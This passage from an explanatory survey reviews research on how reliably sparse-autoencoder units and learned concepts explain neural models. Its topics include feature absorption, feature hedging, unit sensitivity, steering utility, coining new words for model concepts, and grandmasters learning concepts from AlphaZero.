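An SAE may split one concept between several units, so the method also looks for small groups. It starts with the best single unit, then keeps adding the unit that best covers the concept's remaining pictures, until F₁ stops rising. Suppose 100 pictures show stripes. One unit is active in 60 of them, another is active in the other 40, and neither is active in any other picture. The first unit alone has an F₁ of 0.75, and the pair has an F₁ of 1.

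Klotz and colleagues count a group of SAE units as active when any unit in it is active. This works when each unit detects some instances of a concept, but not when each detects only one component of it. They justify using groups with the example of "striped belly", which is split into a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies. Under their rule, that group would also be active for any striped tail or plain belly.

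A unit can also match a label only because it responds to something that occurs with the labelled property, just as the bottleneck models inferred a bird's wings from its species. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of artificial pictures that differ in a single property, such as whether the belly is plain or striped. They then checked whether the units matched to "striped belly" became active when the stripes appeared and inactive when they disappeared.

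They report that only the matching score and this second test, of the measures they tried, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Untrained SAEs are easier to distinguish from trained ones than the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which had learned a good deal. They also found that SAEs with more units matched the labels better but tended to respond less well when a property changed, so they recommend moderate sizes. Having more units makes it more likely that one will fit the labels by coincidence.

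Researchers can use the method to check which labelled concepts an SAE has found, but not to evaluate units that represent something nobody labelled. Finding such units is the main reason to use an SAE instead of TCAV.

### Units that miss cases

A unit may be active only on harmful requests and still be inactive on half of them. The usual detection test would not reveal this, because it compares texts that activate the unit with random texts, few of which are harmful requests that fail to activate it.

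Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps. For each unit they collected 15 activating texts, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the unit's sensitivity, defined as the share of the new texts that activated it. In an SAE with a million units, trained on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the units they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had one of 0.2 or less.

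Some of the new texts may have failed to activate their unit because they didn't express the same concept as the originals. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people some of these texts without saying where each one came from. The participants rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the unit's activating texts, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so most of the failures seem to come from the unit rather than the texts.

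The insensitive units are a small minority, at 6%, although Tian and colleagues describe them as "many". The true figure could be higher or lower, because the researchers had to exclude 79% of the units they sampled, mostly units that were rare or that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the texts. Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more units.

### Absorption

Correlation between concepts can cause a unit that seems to match a human concept to miss some cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a sparse autoencoder unit in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a different unit.

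The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" begins with S, so its activations are the sum of both. With one unit for each concept, the penalty is 2λ. A single unit that points halfway between the two reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of √2λ, about 1.4λ. Training therefore builds the first letter into the "short" unit and switches the "starts with S" unit off for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It arises whenever one concept occurs only together with a more general one.

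In the real SAE, the "short" unit's direction contained about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the direction of the main "starts with S" unit. But the "short" unit was about five times as active on the word "short", so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model became much less likely to name the right first letter. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect if they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction beforehand. The model still represented the first letter of "short", but someone watching only the main unit would have concluded that it didn't.

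Absorption appeared in every SAE tested in the first-letter experiments, including hundreds that other researchers had published. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known. Absorption could also affect a unit for deception, which might fail to activate on one common kind of deception because a more specific unit activates instead. A person reading only the texts that activate the general unit would never see that kind.

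### Hedging

Absorption generally gets worse as an SAE gets more units, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that making the SAE smaller causes a different distortion. When an SAE has too few units to give each concept its own, a unit mixes in parts of other concepts that correlate with its main one.

Suppose concept A occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with B in another 10%, while B never occurs alone. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the SAE has a single unit. If the unit points along A, it misses B in 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.1. If it points along A plus 0.3 of B, the error falls to 0.07, which is about the lowest possible. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the mixed unit, although the pure one would be easier to interpret. If A and B occur together less often than chance, the best unit subtracts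 some of B.

The mixed unit responds more strongly to A when B is present, so its activation carries information about B even though B isn't in its name, much like a leaky score in a concept bottleneck model.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to trained SAEs and continued the training. If an old unit had included part of a concept that a new unit now represented, the old unit's direction should change along the new unit's direction. They found more of this change than random directions would explain. The change was greatest in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but those with 65,536 units also showed some.

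In simple simulations, correlated concepts caused no distortion once the SAE had a unit for each, unless one concept implied the other. But nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents, so researchers can't choose the right number of units in advance. To prevent absorption, a popular design called the matryoshka SAE trains small groups of units to reconstruct the activations by themselves, but this makes hedging worse in those groups.

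Both distortions resemble the problem with correlated input features, where conditional Shapley values assign importance to a feature for the information it carries about another. But in an SAE, the confusion is already in the units themselves before anyone calculates their importance.

### Are more interpretable units more useful?

Researchers can steer a model with an SAE unit by adding the unit's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to shift the text towards the unit's concept. If a high interpretability score means that researchers have understood a unit, the score should help them choose units for steering.

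Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each an average interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so for a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

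The correlation depended on how many units were active per token. It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active units, and slightly negative for those with 520 or 820, though neither negative value was statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues then selected the units that most changed how confident the model was about its next word. Selecting these units improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared. The second correlation may not be comparable with the first, because in their outline of the method they compare interpretability with the improvement in steering instead of the steering score itself.

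A weak relationship is to be expected because the interpretability score is based on the texts that activate a unit, while steering depends on how the unit affects the model's output. A unit could respond reliably to French text but have little influence on whether the model writes French.

### Whose concepts should an explanation use?

All these tests give higher scores to units that fit an existing word or phrase. Klotz and colleagues explicitly define interpretability as agreement with concepts that people understand. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, train a text classifier to use describable concepts. A language model summarises each concept and marks the words that fit its summary. The classifier is then penalised when the concept responds to other words. This may produce a more readable classifier,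 but it doesn't help to explain an existing one. A high automated score is also weaker evidence for such a classifier, because it was trained to optimise a very similar score.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should instead learn some of the model's concepts and give them new words. They assume that models and people divide up the world differently. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a review was positive. Hewitt and colleagues think the name encourages people to assume that the neuron responds to sentiment as humans understand it. A new word would remind people that the model's concept and their own probably differ in ways nobody has yet worked out. The "starts with S" unit has the same problem, since its name leaves out the exception for "short".

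One objection is that existing words suffice, because a longer description can cover any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. People also combine short words into new ones, such as "houseboat", which would be hard to do with long descriptions. Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a model that surpasses people at a task may need concepts people lack, so the gap between model and human concepts could widen.

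In their experiments, Hewitt and colleagues teach a language model new words without changing the rest of the model. One word stands for a limit on length and another for variety in the answers. Both express what people want from the model, so they are better evidence that new words can help people control a model than that people can learn its concepts. A third word stands for what the model itself treats as a good answer, which is closer to the paper's main claim. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it.

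The best evidence that people can learn a model's concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any person. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They kept a direction only if it captured something present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another program could learn from examples of it.

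Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and the study's design, which gave each player four puzzles per concept at each stage.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
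|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but one by only two puzzles and another by only one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero often plays a quiet move instead of an obvious capture.

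The players' comments suggest that they learned something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's position many moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's choice "clever" after seeing the solution. This player had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the earlier puzzles for that concept, but found two of four in new ones. With another concept, a player chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but failed to find its move in a puzzle afterwards.

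The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. The study supports the claim that people can learn concepts beyond those they already have, but it does not show whether new words would help. It also relied on some of the best players in the world, who spent a long time on each position. A biologist studying a model of gene activity might make a similar effort, but a rejected loan applicant needs reasons in words she already knows.

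A new word would need the same test as a familiar one. Someone who has learned it should be able to predict when the unit will be active, including on cases chosen to distinguish the new concept from the nearest ordinary one. For "starts with S", one such case would be the word "short".
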